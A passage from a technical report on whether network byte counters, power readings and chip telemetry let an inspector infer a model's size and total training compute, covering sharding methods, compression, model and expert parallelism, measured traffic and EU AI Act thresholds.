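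A counter records bytes, so the number format matters as well as the number of values. The bytes per parameter (κ) are the bytes that a chip sends in one step for each parameter it holds. A parameter that the chip gathers when it needs it counts as held. The per-chip volume is then

$$v = \kappa \times P \times \frac{n-1}{n}$$

A plain all-reduce of 16-bit gradients sends two values of two bytes each, so κ = 4. Full sharding in 16-bit numbers sends three two-byte values, so κ = 6. Some developers sum gradients in 32-bit numbers because rounding errors accumulate over many additions. PyTorch has separate settings for the parameter format and the gradient exchange format. With 16-bit parameters and 32-bit gradients, full sharding sends 2 + 2 + 4 bytes, so κ = 8. A plain all-reduce of 32-bit gradients also has κ = 8, so even an inspector who knew κ could not always tell which method produced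 it.

Suppose that a chip in a large group sends 48 gigabytes per step for gradients and parameters. The model that fits this reading depends on the method:

| Method | κ | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain all-reduce or ZeRO stage 1 or 2, 16-bit | 4 | 12 billion |
| Full sharding, 16-bit | 6 | 8 billion |
| Full sharding, 16-bit parameters and 32-bit gradients | 8 | 6 billion |
| Full sharding, 16-bit, four micro-batches, gradients exchanged once | 18 | 2.7 billion |

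The first three rows describe ordinary settings with one micro-batch per step, and they already differ by a factor of two.

An inspector who knows how much memory the chip has can rule out some of these cases. At 16 bytes per parameter, plain data parallelism with 12 billion parameters would need 192 gigabytes on every chip, so it is impossible on a chip with 80 gigabytes. Stage 1 has the same κ but, in a large group, needs only a little over 4 bytes per parameter, or about 48 gigabytes here, so the inspector still can't rule out a model of that size.

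### Compressed and less frequent exchanges

Developers can lower κ by sending values in fewer bits. *ZeRO++* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reduced traffic between servers from 6 bytes per parameter to less than 1.5. The chips round each parameter to 8 bits, or one byte, before sending it for the forward pass. They keep a second copy of the parameters within each server, so the gather for the backward pass sends nothing between servers. They send each gradient between servers in 4 bits, or half a byte.

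Rounding gradients this coarsely in a ring would be harmful, because each chip would add to the sum and round it again. In ZeRO++, each chip instead rounds its gradient pieces and sends each piece directly to the chip responsible for it, which adds up the pieces it receives at full precision. Chips in the same server combine their gradients first, which further reduces traffic between servers. Wang and colleagues report that models with up to 13 billion parameters trained about as well with parameters rounded to 8 or 6 bits as without rounding.

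At 1.5 bytes per parameter, the reading of 48 gigabytes would fit a model with 32 billion parameters. But 1.5 applies only to links between servers, and the links inside a server carry additional traffic. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) describes an even narrower split on Frontier, a US supercomputer with AMD chips. Each of its processors consists of two dies that work as separate chips, and Xu and colleagues divided the parameters between just these two. The gathers before the forward and backward passes then use only the link inside the processor, so a network counter does not record them.

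Other methods make the exchange less frequent. In DiLoCo, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, each worker trains its own copy of the model for H steps before the workers average their parameter changes. The original experiments mostly used H = 500. With 32-bit values, κ then averages 8/500, or 0.016 bytes per parameter per step, so an inspector who assumed an exchange at every step would estimate a model 500 times too small. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, exchanges one part of the model at a time and sends 4-bit values.

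A DiLoCo worker can itself be a cluster of chips that combine their gradients at every step. Counters on links inside the cluster would then show ordinary traffic, and only counters on links between clusters would show the reduced traffic.

### Split models: a piece instead of the whole

Sharding and model parallelism both store only part of the model on each chip. Under full sharding, a chip still computes with every parameter, so its traffic reflects the size of the whole model. With model parallelism, however, a chip's gradient covers only its own piece, about P/m parameters if m chips share a replica.

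If eight chips share a replica of GPT-3, each holds about 22 billion of the 175 billion parameters. In 16-bit numbers, each chip's gradient takes up 44 gigabytes, the same as for a chip that holds a complete model of 22 billion parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues describe how 1,024 chips could train a model with a trillion parameters, using 64 replicas of 16 chips each. Each chip's gradient would then cover 62.5 billion parameters. An inspector can multiply the number of parameters per chip by m, the number of chips per replica, to get the size of the model, but has to learn m from another source.

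Even the right m can give a wrong answer, because the pieces are not always equal. Avesani and colleagues divide the twelve layers of their GPT-2-like model among eight chips. The first two and last two chips get one layer each, and the middle four get two each. This leaves room at the ends for the parts of the model that handle the vocabulary. A layer of GPT-2 has about 7 million parameters, and the embeddings, which the first chip holds, have about 39 million.

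| Chip the inspector monitors | Parameters in its piece | Piece × 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (one layer and embeddings) | 46 million | 372 million |
| Second (one layer) | 7 million | 57 million |
| Third (two layers) | 14 million | 113 million |

The model has about 124 million parameters. An estimate from the third chip's traffic is nearly right, while the first chip's traffic gives three times too many parameters and the second's gives less than half the true number. Embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models, so the error would usually be smaller for those models.

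### Activations: traffic that grows with the text

The chips of a split replica also exchange activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. Each layer outputs h numbers per token, so the amount of data is tokens × h × bytes per value, however many parameters the layer has. In the GPT-2-like model, h is 768, so a micro-batch of 32,768 tokens with 16-bit values produces about 50 megabytes per layer.

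In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplications within each layer. Each chip gets only part of the result, so they combine their parts in an all-reduce, the operation they also use for gradients. In the standard scheme, each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With twelve layers and two micro-batches per step, this makes 4 × 12 × 2 = 96 all-reduces of 50 megabytes each, or 4.8 gigabytes of data per step. The gradient of the whole model is 256 megabytes, about a nineteenth of that.

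Avesani and colleagues draw both kinds of traffic on one timeline, with the gradient at its full 256 megabytes. They present the timeline as an illustration and not as a measurement of a real run, and in a real run the contrast would be larger. If eight chips share each layer, each holds only an eighth of the parameters, and its gradient is 32 megabytes. Suppose that the cluster has eight such replicas, or 64 chips. In rings of eight, each chip would send the following in every step:

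| Traffic | Data to combine | Bytes sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, 96 all-reduces | 4.8 GB | 8.5 GB |
| Gradients, one all-reduce | 32 MB | 56 MB |

More than 99% of the bytes are activations. An inspector who mistook all the bytes for gradients would estimate about 2.4 billion parameters, even though the chip holds 16 million and the model has 128 million. The developer can increase the activation traffic by recalculating intermediate results to save memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues count six all-reduces per layer in that case, which would raise the activation traffic to 12.7 gigabytes.

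The ratio is less extreme for larger models. A transformer layer has about 12h² parameters. If m chips share each layer and their replica processes b tokens per step, each chip sends about 2 × 12h²/m gradient values per layer and 4 × 2 × b × h activation values. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\text{activation traffic}}{\text{gradient traffic}} \approx \frac{b \times m}{3h}$$

For the GPT-2-like model the formula gives 228, more than the 151 in the table, because it leaves out the embeddings, which add to the gradient. For GPT-3 (h = 12,288), with eight chips per replica and 32,768 tokens per replica in each step, the ratio would be about 7. Doubling the tokens would double the activation traffic and leave the gradient traffic unchanged. The number of activation bytes therefore depends on how much text one replica processes, and it can't be used to infer how many replicas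 there are.

In pipeline parallelism, where each chip holds different layers, a chip sends activations to the next chip and the corresponding gradients back to the previous one. In the GPT-2-like model, a chip in the middle of the pipeline sends about 100 megabytes for each micro-batch of 32,768 tokens, or 200 megabytes per step. It sends at most another 57 megabytes to combine gradients for its two layers. Developers often use smaller micro-batches so that fewer chips sit idle, which changes the size and timing of the transfers but not the total bytes sent.

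An inspector with several counters can separate some of this traffic. Tensor parallelism needs very fast links, so developers usually keep it within one server, where its bytes pass over NVLink. Gradient exchanges and pipeline transfers more often go between servers. A network card's count therefore probably includes much less activation traffic than an NVLink count, though pipeline transfers can still outweigh the gradients, as they do in this example. Tensor-parallel and gradient traffic also differ in timing. Avesani and colleagues estimate one tensor-parallel all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds during the backward pass, whereas the gradient exchange happens once per step.

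### Mixture-of-experts models: more parameters than the arithmetic uses

Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model has some layers that contain many blocks of parameters, called experts. A small network called a router sends each token to only a few experts, so the parameters that act on any one token, called active parameters, are far fewer than the total. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

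The gradient covers all the parameters, because a batch contains so many tokens that practically every expert receives some. If an expert receives no tokens on a particular chip, that chip can still take part in the exchange with a gradient of zeros. PyTorch has a setting for this, since chips that tried to exchange different sets of gradients would not match up. The arithmetic, however, depends on the active parameters, so for these models the compute rule becomes

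$$C \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

An inspector who correctly worked out DeepSeek-V3's total number of parameters but then used it in the rule for dense models would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 18. DeepSeek reports that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the 37 billion active parameters, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold in the EU AI Act. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

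The ratio varies from model to model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in 2025, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Huawei's Ascend chips, trains it on 16 dies with full sharding and no model parallelism. In such a setup, the chips gather all the experts, including those a given token doesn't use. With 16-bit numbers and one micro-batch per step, each die would send about 169 gigabytes per step. A dense model of the same total size would produce the same traffic but need ten times the arithmetic per token.

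Developers often use expert parallelism instead, placing the experts on different chips. Each chip then sends its tokens' activations to the chips that hold the chosen experts and later receives the results. For eight chips and one expert per token, Avesani and colleagues calculate that a chip sends 44 megabytes in each transfer. Each layer with experts requires two transfers in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If all twelve layers of their model had experts, each chip would send 4.2 gigabytes in a step with two micro-batches. Choosing two experts per token would double this.

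Expert parallelism also means that one chip can exchange gradients with groups of different sizes. Every chip holds the same attention layers, which compare tokens with one another, so all the chips in the run combine the gradients for those layers. Only the chips that hold a copy of a given expert combine its gradients. If a run has 128 chips and each full set of a layer's experts is spread over eight, each expert has 16 copies. The group size n would then be 128 for the attention layers and 16 for the experts.

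### When an inspector can work out the model's size

For a model split into equal pieces, an inspector can calculate the total number of parameters from one chip's volume with

$$P_{\text{total}} = m \times \frac{v}{\kappa} \times \frac{n}{n-1}$$

The group size n matters least, since the last factor is at most 1.14 for groups of eight or more chips.

The volume v must include the gradient and parameter traffic of a single step and nothing else. This traffic is easiest to isolate when the developer does not split the model, because the chips then exchange almost no activations. If the model is split, the inspector needs either separate counts for different links or readings frequent enough to pick out the gradient exchange. The inspector must also divide a running total for the whole run by the number of steps, which has to come from another source.

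To find κ, the inspector needs to know the number formats, the sharding method, the number of micro-batches if the chips gather parameters repeatedly, and whether the developer used compression or local updates. These are settings in the training software, as are m and the layout of the pieces. A traffic total can't help identify them, so the inspector would have to get them from the developer's records or from the software itself. Frequent readings could help with some of them, because gathering parameters for every micro-batch produces a different traffic pattern from exchanging data once per step.

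A byte count therefore gives a good estimate of model size when the model is dense and unsplit, the number format is known, and each step has one exchange of known type. If the inspector knows only that κ is between 4 and 8 and that a replica occupies between one and eight chips, the reading of 48 gigabytes fits any model from 6 billion to 96 billion parameters.

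## Measurements: does real traffic follow the formula?

The volume formula, 2(n − 1)/n × G per chip, counts the data that an all-reduce moves. A byte counter may show a different number, because real links also carry headers, control messages and unrelated traffic. Engineers mostly measure communication between chips with benchmarks that time an exchange and use the formula to calculate the bytes. Only readings from the links can test the formula, and the published ones come from small clusters. In the one run detailed enough for a direct comparison, the reading is 16% above the prediction, which is close enough to estimate the size of the gradient but not the number of chips.

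### Benchmarks that assume the byte count

NVIDIA's *Benchmarking* describes nccl-tests, the company's open-source suite for checking that exchanges between chips are fast and give correct results. For each exchange, the suite reports two speeds. Algorithm bandwidth is the size of the data divided by the elapsed time t. Bus bandwidth is the algorithm bandwidth multiplied by a fixed factor, which for an all-reduce comes from the volume formula:

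$$\text{algorithm bandwidth} = \frac{G}{t} \qquad\qquad \text{bus bandwidth} = \frac{G}{t} \times \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

If eight chips combine a gradient of one gigabyte in 5 milliseconds, the algorithm bandwidth is 200 gigabytes per second and the bus bandwidth is 1.75 times that, or 350. The benchmark measures only the time. In *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply calls bus bandwidth "simply a calculation". It is meant to be compared with the speed of the links, which engineers measure separately. NVIDIA's *Performance and tuning* recommends this comparison and says the links are probably not the cause if tools that test them directly show the expected speed but NCCL is slow.

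Other manufacturers have similar benchmarks. AMD's *RCCL Benchmarking* recommends bus bandwidth for judging how well large exchanges use the hardware, and algorithm bandwidth for transfers between two chips. In AWS's example for its Trainium chips, two chips combine 32 mebibytes in 768 microseconds. The factor for two chips is 1, so both bandwidths are the same, 40.69 gigabytes per second. This figure takes a gigabyte to be 2³⁰ bytes. With 10⁹ bytes, the unit in NVIDIA's code, it would be 43.7, or 7% higher.

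Bus bandwidth can differ from the actual traffic because the factor is fixed. Suppose each chip can send 350 gigabytes per second and a switch adds the gradients. Each of the eight chips then sends one gigabyte, which takes at least 2.9 milliseconds. At that speed the benchmark would report a bus bandwidth of 612 gigabytes per second, although each chip sent only 350 gigabytes per second.

A bus bandwidth that stays the same as the group grows is still useful evidence. It means elapsed time grows in proportion to 2(n − 1)/n, or by 14% between 8 and 1,024 chips. If the links run at the same speed at every group size, this rules out methods in which each chip sends much more as the group grows. With latency-optimal recursive doubling, for example, the volume each chip sends would rise from 3G to 10G, and the bus bandwidth would fall by about two-thirds. If every chip sent its gradient to every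 other chip, the bus bandwidth would fall by more than 99%. But between 64 and 1,024 chips, the formula predicts that volume rises by only 1.5%, and a small change in link speed could hide or imitate that rise.

*NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) used NCCL Inspector, a software logger, to record the size and duration of a sample of exchanges while Nemotron-4, an NVIDIA language model, trained on up to 2,048 H100 chips. For the version with 15 billion parameters, the average bus bandwidth of the main exchanges hardly changed as the data-parallel groups grew from 8 to 1,024 chips. This fits the formula, but the average also includes exchanges between pairs of chips that share a replica, and those groups stay at two chips however large the cluster is. The most precise figures, which vary by about 1%, cover only these pairs, so they are not evidence about larger groups.

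Time is also an unreliable measure of bytes. In a 16-chip run with one slow server, Jia and colleagues found that the average bus bandwidth of the main exchange fell to between a quarter and a third of its normal value. The messages were the same size as before but took longer.

### Reading the links during training

*Bandwidth Characterization of DeepSpeed on Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Hanindhito, Patel and John, 2024) reports counter readings from a cluster of two Dell servers, each with two network cards and four NVIDIA A100 chips connected by NVLink. The researchers trained GPT-2-like models with plain data parallelism, the three ZeRO stages, and Megatron-LM, which splits the model across chips. The paper gives transfer rates for each server, added up over all its links and both directions. It does not report bytes per step or test the ring formula.

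One of their runs gives enough detail to test the formula. Four chips in one server trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters using plain data parallelism, and a profiler timed one step at 471 milliseconds. With two bytes per value, the gradient is 2.8 gigabytes. The formula predicts that each chip sends 1.5 times the gradient's size, or 4.2 gigabytes, and receives the same amount. Counting both directions, the four chips' total is 33.6 gigabytes per step, or 71 gigabytes per second. The NVLink counters showed an average of 83 gigabytes per second.

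The reading is 16% above the prediction. At four bytes per gradient value, the prediction would have been 143 gigabytes per second, so the reading clearly fits the two-byte format better. An inspector who knew the method, the format and the step time, and that at least four chips took part, would estimate between 1.2 and 1.6 billion parameters, a range that includes the true number.

The same reading corresponds to 1.75G per chip, for which the ring formula gives eight chips instead of the actual four. Part of the error may come from the step time, because the profiler timed a single step while the counters recorded an average over many. An average step of 405 milliseconds would remove the whole error. Even in a group of four, a modest error in one input can double the estimated number of chips.

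The study also supports the prediction that full sharding needs more traffic. With two servers, ZeRO stage 3 sent 34% more bytes per parameter than stage 1 and 44% more than stage 2, somewhat less than the 50% that ZeRO's developers predicted. These figures come from dividing the traffic rate by the rate of arithmetic, which allows a comparison per parameter because all the runs processed the same number of tokens per step. Hanindhito and colleagues compare bytes per second instead. They found a rate 55% higher in stage 3 than in stages 1 and 2, and note that this is in line with the prediction, but their comparison doesn't adjust for model size, which ranged from 6.4 billion parameters in stage 1 to 13.5 billion in stage 3.

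*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers larger GPT models, with 39 to 145 billion parameters, trained on NVIDIA Hopper chips. It compares the traffic of one training step with formulas based on the model's dimensions and layout, and reports close agreement for tensor-parallel, pipeline and data-parallel traffic. However, it gives no numerical error for the byte counts and does not explain how they were measured. Its accuracy figure of about 95% is for predictions of time.

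These results test the gradient formula only weakly. More than 99% of the traffic came from tensor parallelism, so a 50% error in the gradient traffic would change the total by less than half a percent. Most of the runs also had only two replicas, and with n = 2 the formula simply predicts that each chip sends G.

Jia and colleagues found a very different mix of traffic in the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 run, where 70% of the logged bytes belonged to exchanges between servers. That run used 32 replicas, and the logger recorded message sizes from a sample of exchanges, not the bytes that crossed each link. In Li and colleagues' 39-billion-parameter run, each replica processed about 98,000 tokens per step, which produces a lot of activation traffic. An inspector can't assume that either mix is typical.

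### How the bytes divide between links

A ring that passes through a server with eight chips makes seven hops inside the server and one hop to the next server. With only one ring, the last chip in each server would send all its data through its network card, and the other seven would send all theirs over NVLink. To use all eight network cards, the software can run eight rings at once. Each ring carries an eighth of the gradient and leaves the server from a different chip.

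In a large group, each chip sends about 2G in total. Each chip is the last in one ring, so it sends an eighth of its data, or 0.25G, through its network card and the other seven-eighths, or 1.75G, over NVLink. For the GPT-2-like model with a gradient of 256 megabytes, this comes to 64 megabytes through the network card and 448 megabytes over NVLink. An inspector who mistook the network card's count for the chip's total traffic would estimate a model eight times too small.

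Another problem is that the NVLink count is almost exactly the same for a run with 8 chips as for a run with 8,000. If a run uses only the eight chips of one server, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 × G, which is also 1.75G, all over NVLink. The network card's count would at least show whether the run extends beyond one server.

The two-server runs by Hanindhito and colleagues are a good test of this division. The NVLink and network rates in each run depend on the same step time, which cancels out of their ratio. With four chips per server, a ring makes three hops over NVLink for every hop over the network, so the ratio should be 3. In a tree, each server's four chips form a chain of three links. Each link carries G in each direction, for a total of 6G, while the server sends only G over the network, so the ratio should be 6. The next table gives the measured averages in gigabytes per second.

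| Method | NVLink | Network | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain data parallelism | 60.2 | 9.28 | 6.5 |
| Megatron-LM | 88.3 | 13.8 | 6.4 |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 52.7 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 34.3 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 52.2 | 16.3 | 3.2 |

The ratios for plain data parallelism and Megatron-LM, which both rely on all-reduces, are close to the prediction for a tree. Those for Stages 2 and 3, which exchange pieces of the model, are close to the prediction for a ring. All four ratios are 7% to 9% higher than predicted, possibly because the NVLink readings include more protocol overhead than the network readings. Stage 1's ratio falls between the two predictions, so Stage 1 may combine both methods.

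The absolute rates for plain data parallelism also fit a tree. The two-server run performed 80 trillion operations per second per chip, compared with 109.5 trillion in one server, so a step should have taken about 645 milliseconds. At that step time, a tree would send 8.7 gigabytes per second over the network and a ring would send 15.2. The measured rate was 9.3.

An inspector who assumed a ring would therefore have misinterpreted the network counter by a wide margin, even though the software was standard and the formula for the total was correct.

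### Why a counter departs from the formula

Some of the extra bytes are packet headers, which carry addresses and error checks. Their share depends on the link and the packet size. In a stress test, Hanindhito and colleagues sent data from a server's memory through the network cards at 46 gigabytes per second. The same transfer measured 48.9 gigabytes per second, or 6% more, on the PCIe links between the processors and these cards.

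Different tools can disagree by much more than this. During the two-server training runs, the PCIe tool measured only about two-thirds as much traffic on the links to the network cards as the network counters recorded, although all of that traffic had to cross those links. The PCIe tool monitors the server's main processors, so it may have missed some of the data that the AI chips sent directly to the network cards. An inspector would need to test each counter with a transfer of known size before relying on it.

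NCCL's low-latency protocols, LL128 and LL, add markers that tell the receiving chip when the data has arrived. The markers make up about 6% of the bytes in LL128. They make up half the bytes in LL, according to *NCCL Performance*, a set of online notes on the library, while the Simple protocol uses none. A counter that included the markers would show twice the expected volume for an exchange over LL.

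The effect should be small for large gradients, because NCCL uses LL mainly for short messages. In the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 run, all-reduces and broadcasts together made up less than 0.4% of the logged bytes, so doubling their bytes would hardly change the total. The largest groups used these operations only for small messages. Finding out which protocol a particular exchange used is harder. SPCL (2025), a research group at ETH Zurich, lists the protocol among NCCL's key tuning choices and describes the library as not well documented.

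Lost packets can also raise the count, because a counter of all outgoing bytes includes a packet twice if the network card resends it. The Ethernet system in the two-server cluster is designed to prevent such losses by signaling senders to pause when a receiver is close to overloaded.

Loading training text adds very little network traffic. In the GPT-2-like example, each of eight chips processes 65,536 tokens per step. At four bytes per token, that is about 260 kilobytes, compared with 448 megabytes of gradient traffic.

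Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save to restart after a failure, are larger but less frequent. At twelve bytes per parameter, this model's parameters and optimizer state take up about 1.5 gigabytes, as much as one chip sends for gradients in three or four steps. If one chip saves a checkpoint every thousand steps, its traffic rises by about 0.3%. The increase would appear on its PCIe link or network card, not on its NVLink connections.

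Moving the optimizer state to the server's main memory has a much larger effect on PCIe traffic. In one server, Hanindhito and colleagues measured an average of 1.03 gigabytes per second on the PCIe links to the AI chips with ZeRO stage 2. When they moved the optimizer state out of the chips' memory to train a larger model on the same number of chips, the average rose to 16.4 gigabytes per second.

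### Bursts that mark the steps

An inspector can count the steps from frequent readings only if the traffic has a regular pattern. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies of production clusters that found that traffic repeats from step to step, including a 2024 study by Gangidi and colleagues of the Ethernet network that Meta uses for AI training. Li and colleagues argue that this work mostly showed only the repetition, and they examine the pattern within a step.

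Measurements of one chip's traffic over time during training of a GPT model with 145 billion parameters show regular bursts separated by periods of calculation. Each micro-batch produces one block of bursts in the forward pass and another in the backward pass, so a step with 32 micro-batches contains 64 blocks. An inspector who mistook each block for a step would overestimate the number of steps 64-fold and underestimate the traffic per step by the same factor. The gradient exchange at the end of the step is a better marker because it happens only once per step.

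The pauses between bursts are sometimes short. Li and colleagues also examined production jobs on 384 to 1,664 chips from a partner company. Communication took up to 20% of the step time for one of the five models and up to 55% for another. Speeds can also change during a run. In the large Nemotron-4 run, exchanges between servers were slow or uneven for about the first 70 seconds and then steady.

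In a dense model, traffic volume is the same in every step unless the settings change, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can vary because a router assigns each token to experts. Li and colleagues followed a small mixture-of-experts model, with 1.3 billion parameters, through its first 500 steps. Its router could send each token to one or two experts. It sent tokens to two experts increasingly often, so the average traffic between chips rose. A sample of a few early steps would have underestimated the later traffic.

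### Recognizing training from power and telemetry

Power consumption also reflects the alternation between calculation and communication. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange gradients, so the power of a large training run rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the chips could detect this rhythm.

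The simulated data centres ran one large workload, either training or inference, alongside several smaller jobs. Inference, which means using a trained model to produce answers, has no fixed rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. Training does have a rhythm, but it drifts as chips heat up or a slow component delays a step. The detector therefore looks for a rhythm whose frequency can change gradually, instead of a sharp peak at one frequency.

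When the operator hides nothing, this method detects at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of inference cases. The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. These results come from simulated power traces, not from a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues caution that the method detects a periodic schedule, so other workloads with a similar cycle can trigger it.

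An observer who followed the rhythm throughout a run could count its steps. At one step per second, a day of training has 86,400 steps. But a step's length depends on the model size, batch size, layout and hardware, so the rhythm alone does not show how many chips took part or how many tokens they processed.

Rahman and Tajdari recognized training from readings taken on the chips. They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, using up to eight chips at a time. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as scientific computing and video processing. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts readings into categories, to distinguish training from everything else.

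The classifier was right 98.2% of the time with 30 seconds of readings and almost as accurate with five seconds. It recognized 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly labelled 3.1% of the others as training. It also worked well on a chip model it had not seen, as long as its training data covered the other eight.

The classifier's nine signals include power, temperature and PCIe traffic, but not NVLink traffic, so its data can miss most gradient bytes. In Hanindhito and colleagues' one-server run with plain data parallelism, NVLink carried 83 gigabytes per second, while the PCIe links to the chips carried only 0.61. The classifier can still recognize training because the backward pass adds work. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

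Both methods detect training but don't measure the size of a run. The power method relies on a rhythm that can be the same in small and large runs. The classifier gives a yes-or-no result for the chips it monitors, and the result would be yes whether a chip was one of eight or one of ten thousand.

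## Calculation: what one chip's count establishes about total training compute

Suppose an inspector knows exactly how many bytes one chip sent for gradients and parameters over a whole training run. To calculate the run's total compute, the inspector still needs to know how much text all the chips together processed in each step. The inspector can't work this out from the chip's byte count, even when combined with a count of the same chip's arithmetic.

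### From bytes to compute

Let S be the number of steps in a run and P the number of parameters in a dense model. If m chips share each replica, one chip holds P/m parameters and sends κ bytes for each of them in every step. Over the whole run it sends

$$V = \kappa \times \frac{P}{m} \times S$$

This leaves out the factor (n − 1)/n, which is above 0.99 for groups of more than 100 chips. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, wrote training compute as a product that also contains P and S:

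$$C \approx 6 \times P \times B \times S$$

The equation for V gives P × S = mV/κ. Substituting this into the equation for C gives

$$C \approx \frac{6 \times B \times m \times V}{\kappa}$$

The global batch B is the number of tokens that one replica processes in a step, b, times the number of replicas, N/m. With this substitution m cancels:

$$C \approx \frac{6 \times b \times N \times V}{\kappa}$$

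An inspector can use either form, but both contain something that the counter doesn't supply.

| Quantity | Meaning | Where the inspector gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | Bytes one chip sends for gradients and parameters over the run | The byte counter |
| κ | Bytes sent per parameter held, per step | An assumption, or the developer's software settings |
| m | Chips per replica | An assumption, or the developer's software settings |
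| B | Tokens per step, all replicas together | Missing |
| b and N (instead of B and m) | Tokens per step for one replica, and chips in the run | Missing |

Developers in the EU have to make the same calculation for their own models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to do it. One multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed the chips achieve. The other multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

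The Commission's first method requires N, and its second requires B × S. A developer has these figures in its records, but an inspector with only one byte counter doesn't have them. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues argue that auditors would benefit from mechanisms that verify how many chips took part in a particular run.

### One byte count, two very different runs

As an example, a developer might train a 400-billion-parameter model for 500,000 steps with pure data parallelism. Each chip processes 2,048 tokens per step. The chips combine 16-bit gradients in a plain all-reduce, so κ = 4, and each chip sends 1.6 terabytes per step, or 800 petabytes over the run. The next table compares a run on 2,048 chips with a run on 16,384.

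| | 2,048 chips | 16,384 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global batch | 4.2 million tokens | 33.6 million tokens |
| Text processed in the run | 2.1 trillion tokens | 16.8 trillion tokens |
| Bytes sent by one chip | 799.6 PB | 799.95 PB |
| Arithmetic of one chip | 2.46 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.46 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Training compute | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The larger run uses eight times as much compute, and the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two totals. The byte counts differ by 0.04%, because (n − 1)/n is slightly closer to 1 in the larger group. That difference is far too small to tell the runs apart, since a real reading can differ from the prediction by 16%, as in Hanindhito and colleagues' one-server run.

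The running time doesn't distinguish the two runs either. In an example with NVIDIA H100 chips, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%. At that speed, each chip in both runs needs about ten seconds of calculation per step and a little over eight weeks in total. The larger ring needs more rounds, but at 6 microseconds per round, the extra rounds add less than 0.2 seconds to a step.

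The example ignores memory limits. At 16 bytes per parameter, each chip would need 6.4 terabytes of memory, but an H100 has 80 gigabytes. A real developer could use full sharding, which raises κ to 6. Each chip would then send about 1.2 exabytes instead of 800 petabytes in both the small and the large run, but the training compute of each run would not change.

For this model and number of steps, the run exceeds 10^25 FLOP if the global batch is larger than about 8.3 million tokens. At 2,048 tokens per chip, a batch of that size takes about 4,070 chips. One chip's byte count is nearly the same just above and just below this threshold, so the inspector needs to know the batch size or the number of chips to tell whether the run exceeds it.

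Conversely, runs with equal compute can have very different byte counts. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) describes experiments that all used 100 billion tokens, with global batches from 1 million to 32 million tokens. The smallest batch takes about 100,000 steps and the largest about 3,100. With a billion parameters and κ = 4, a chip would send 400 terabytes with the smallest batch and 12.5 terabytes with the largest, although C is the same. Rajbhandari and colleagues note more generally that data-parallel traffic is inversely proportional to the batch size.

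### Separating parameters from steps

A running total gives the inspector only the product of parameters (P) and steps (S). A total of 800 petabytes fits 400 billion parameters and 500,000 steps, but it also fits 40 billion parameters and 5 million steps, or 4 trillion parameters and 50,000 steps. If all three runs have the same global batch, they also have the same total compute, C, because C then depends only on P × S.

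The ambiguity matters when the inspector wants to compare the result with the developer's declaration or work out how much memory the model needs. Time-stamped readings resolve it. In the example, they would show 500,000 exchanges of 1.6 terabytes each. The size of each exchange gives the number of parameters, and the number of exchanges gives the number of steps.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used network records to divide training runs on a production platform into steps. It examines the gaps between successive transfers, which are much shorter within a step than between steps. It marks a boundary when a statistical test gives a probability of change above 95%. It reconstructed the timelines with an error of at most 0.3%.

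Jiang and colleagues had more information than a byte counter provides, because their records from network switches listed the sender, receiver, size and start time of each transfer. They used the sizes to tell gradient exchanges from pipeline transfers, which are all the same size between a given pair of chips. An inspector with readings from one chip would have to recognize the gradient exchange from the timing and size of the bursts alone.

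Step times also limit how much text the chip can have processed. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^15 operations in a ten-second step. Training on one token takes 6 × 400 billion operations, so the chip can't have processed more than about 4,100 tokens per step. The true figure in the example is 2,048. This gives the inspector an upper limit on b, but the limit is the same whether the run has 2,048 chips or 16,384.

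### A FLOP counter on the same chip

Some chips can measure their own arithmetic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, the H100 already has a FLOP counter. Let F be the number of operations that one chip performs during the run. A replica performs 6 × P × b operations per step, and its m chips share them equally, so

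$$F = \frac{6 \times P \times b \times S}{m} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{F}{V} = \frac{6b}{\kappa}$$

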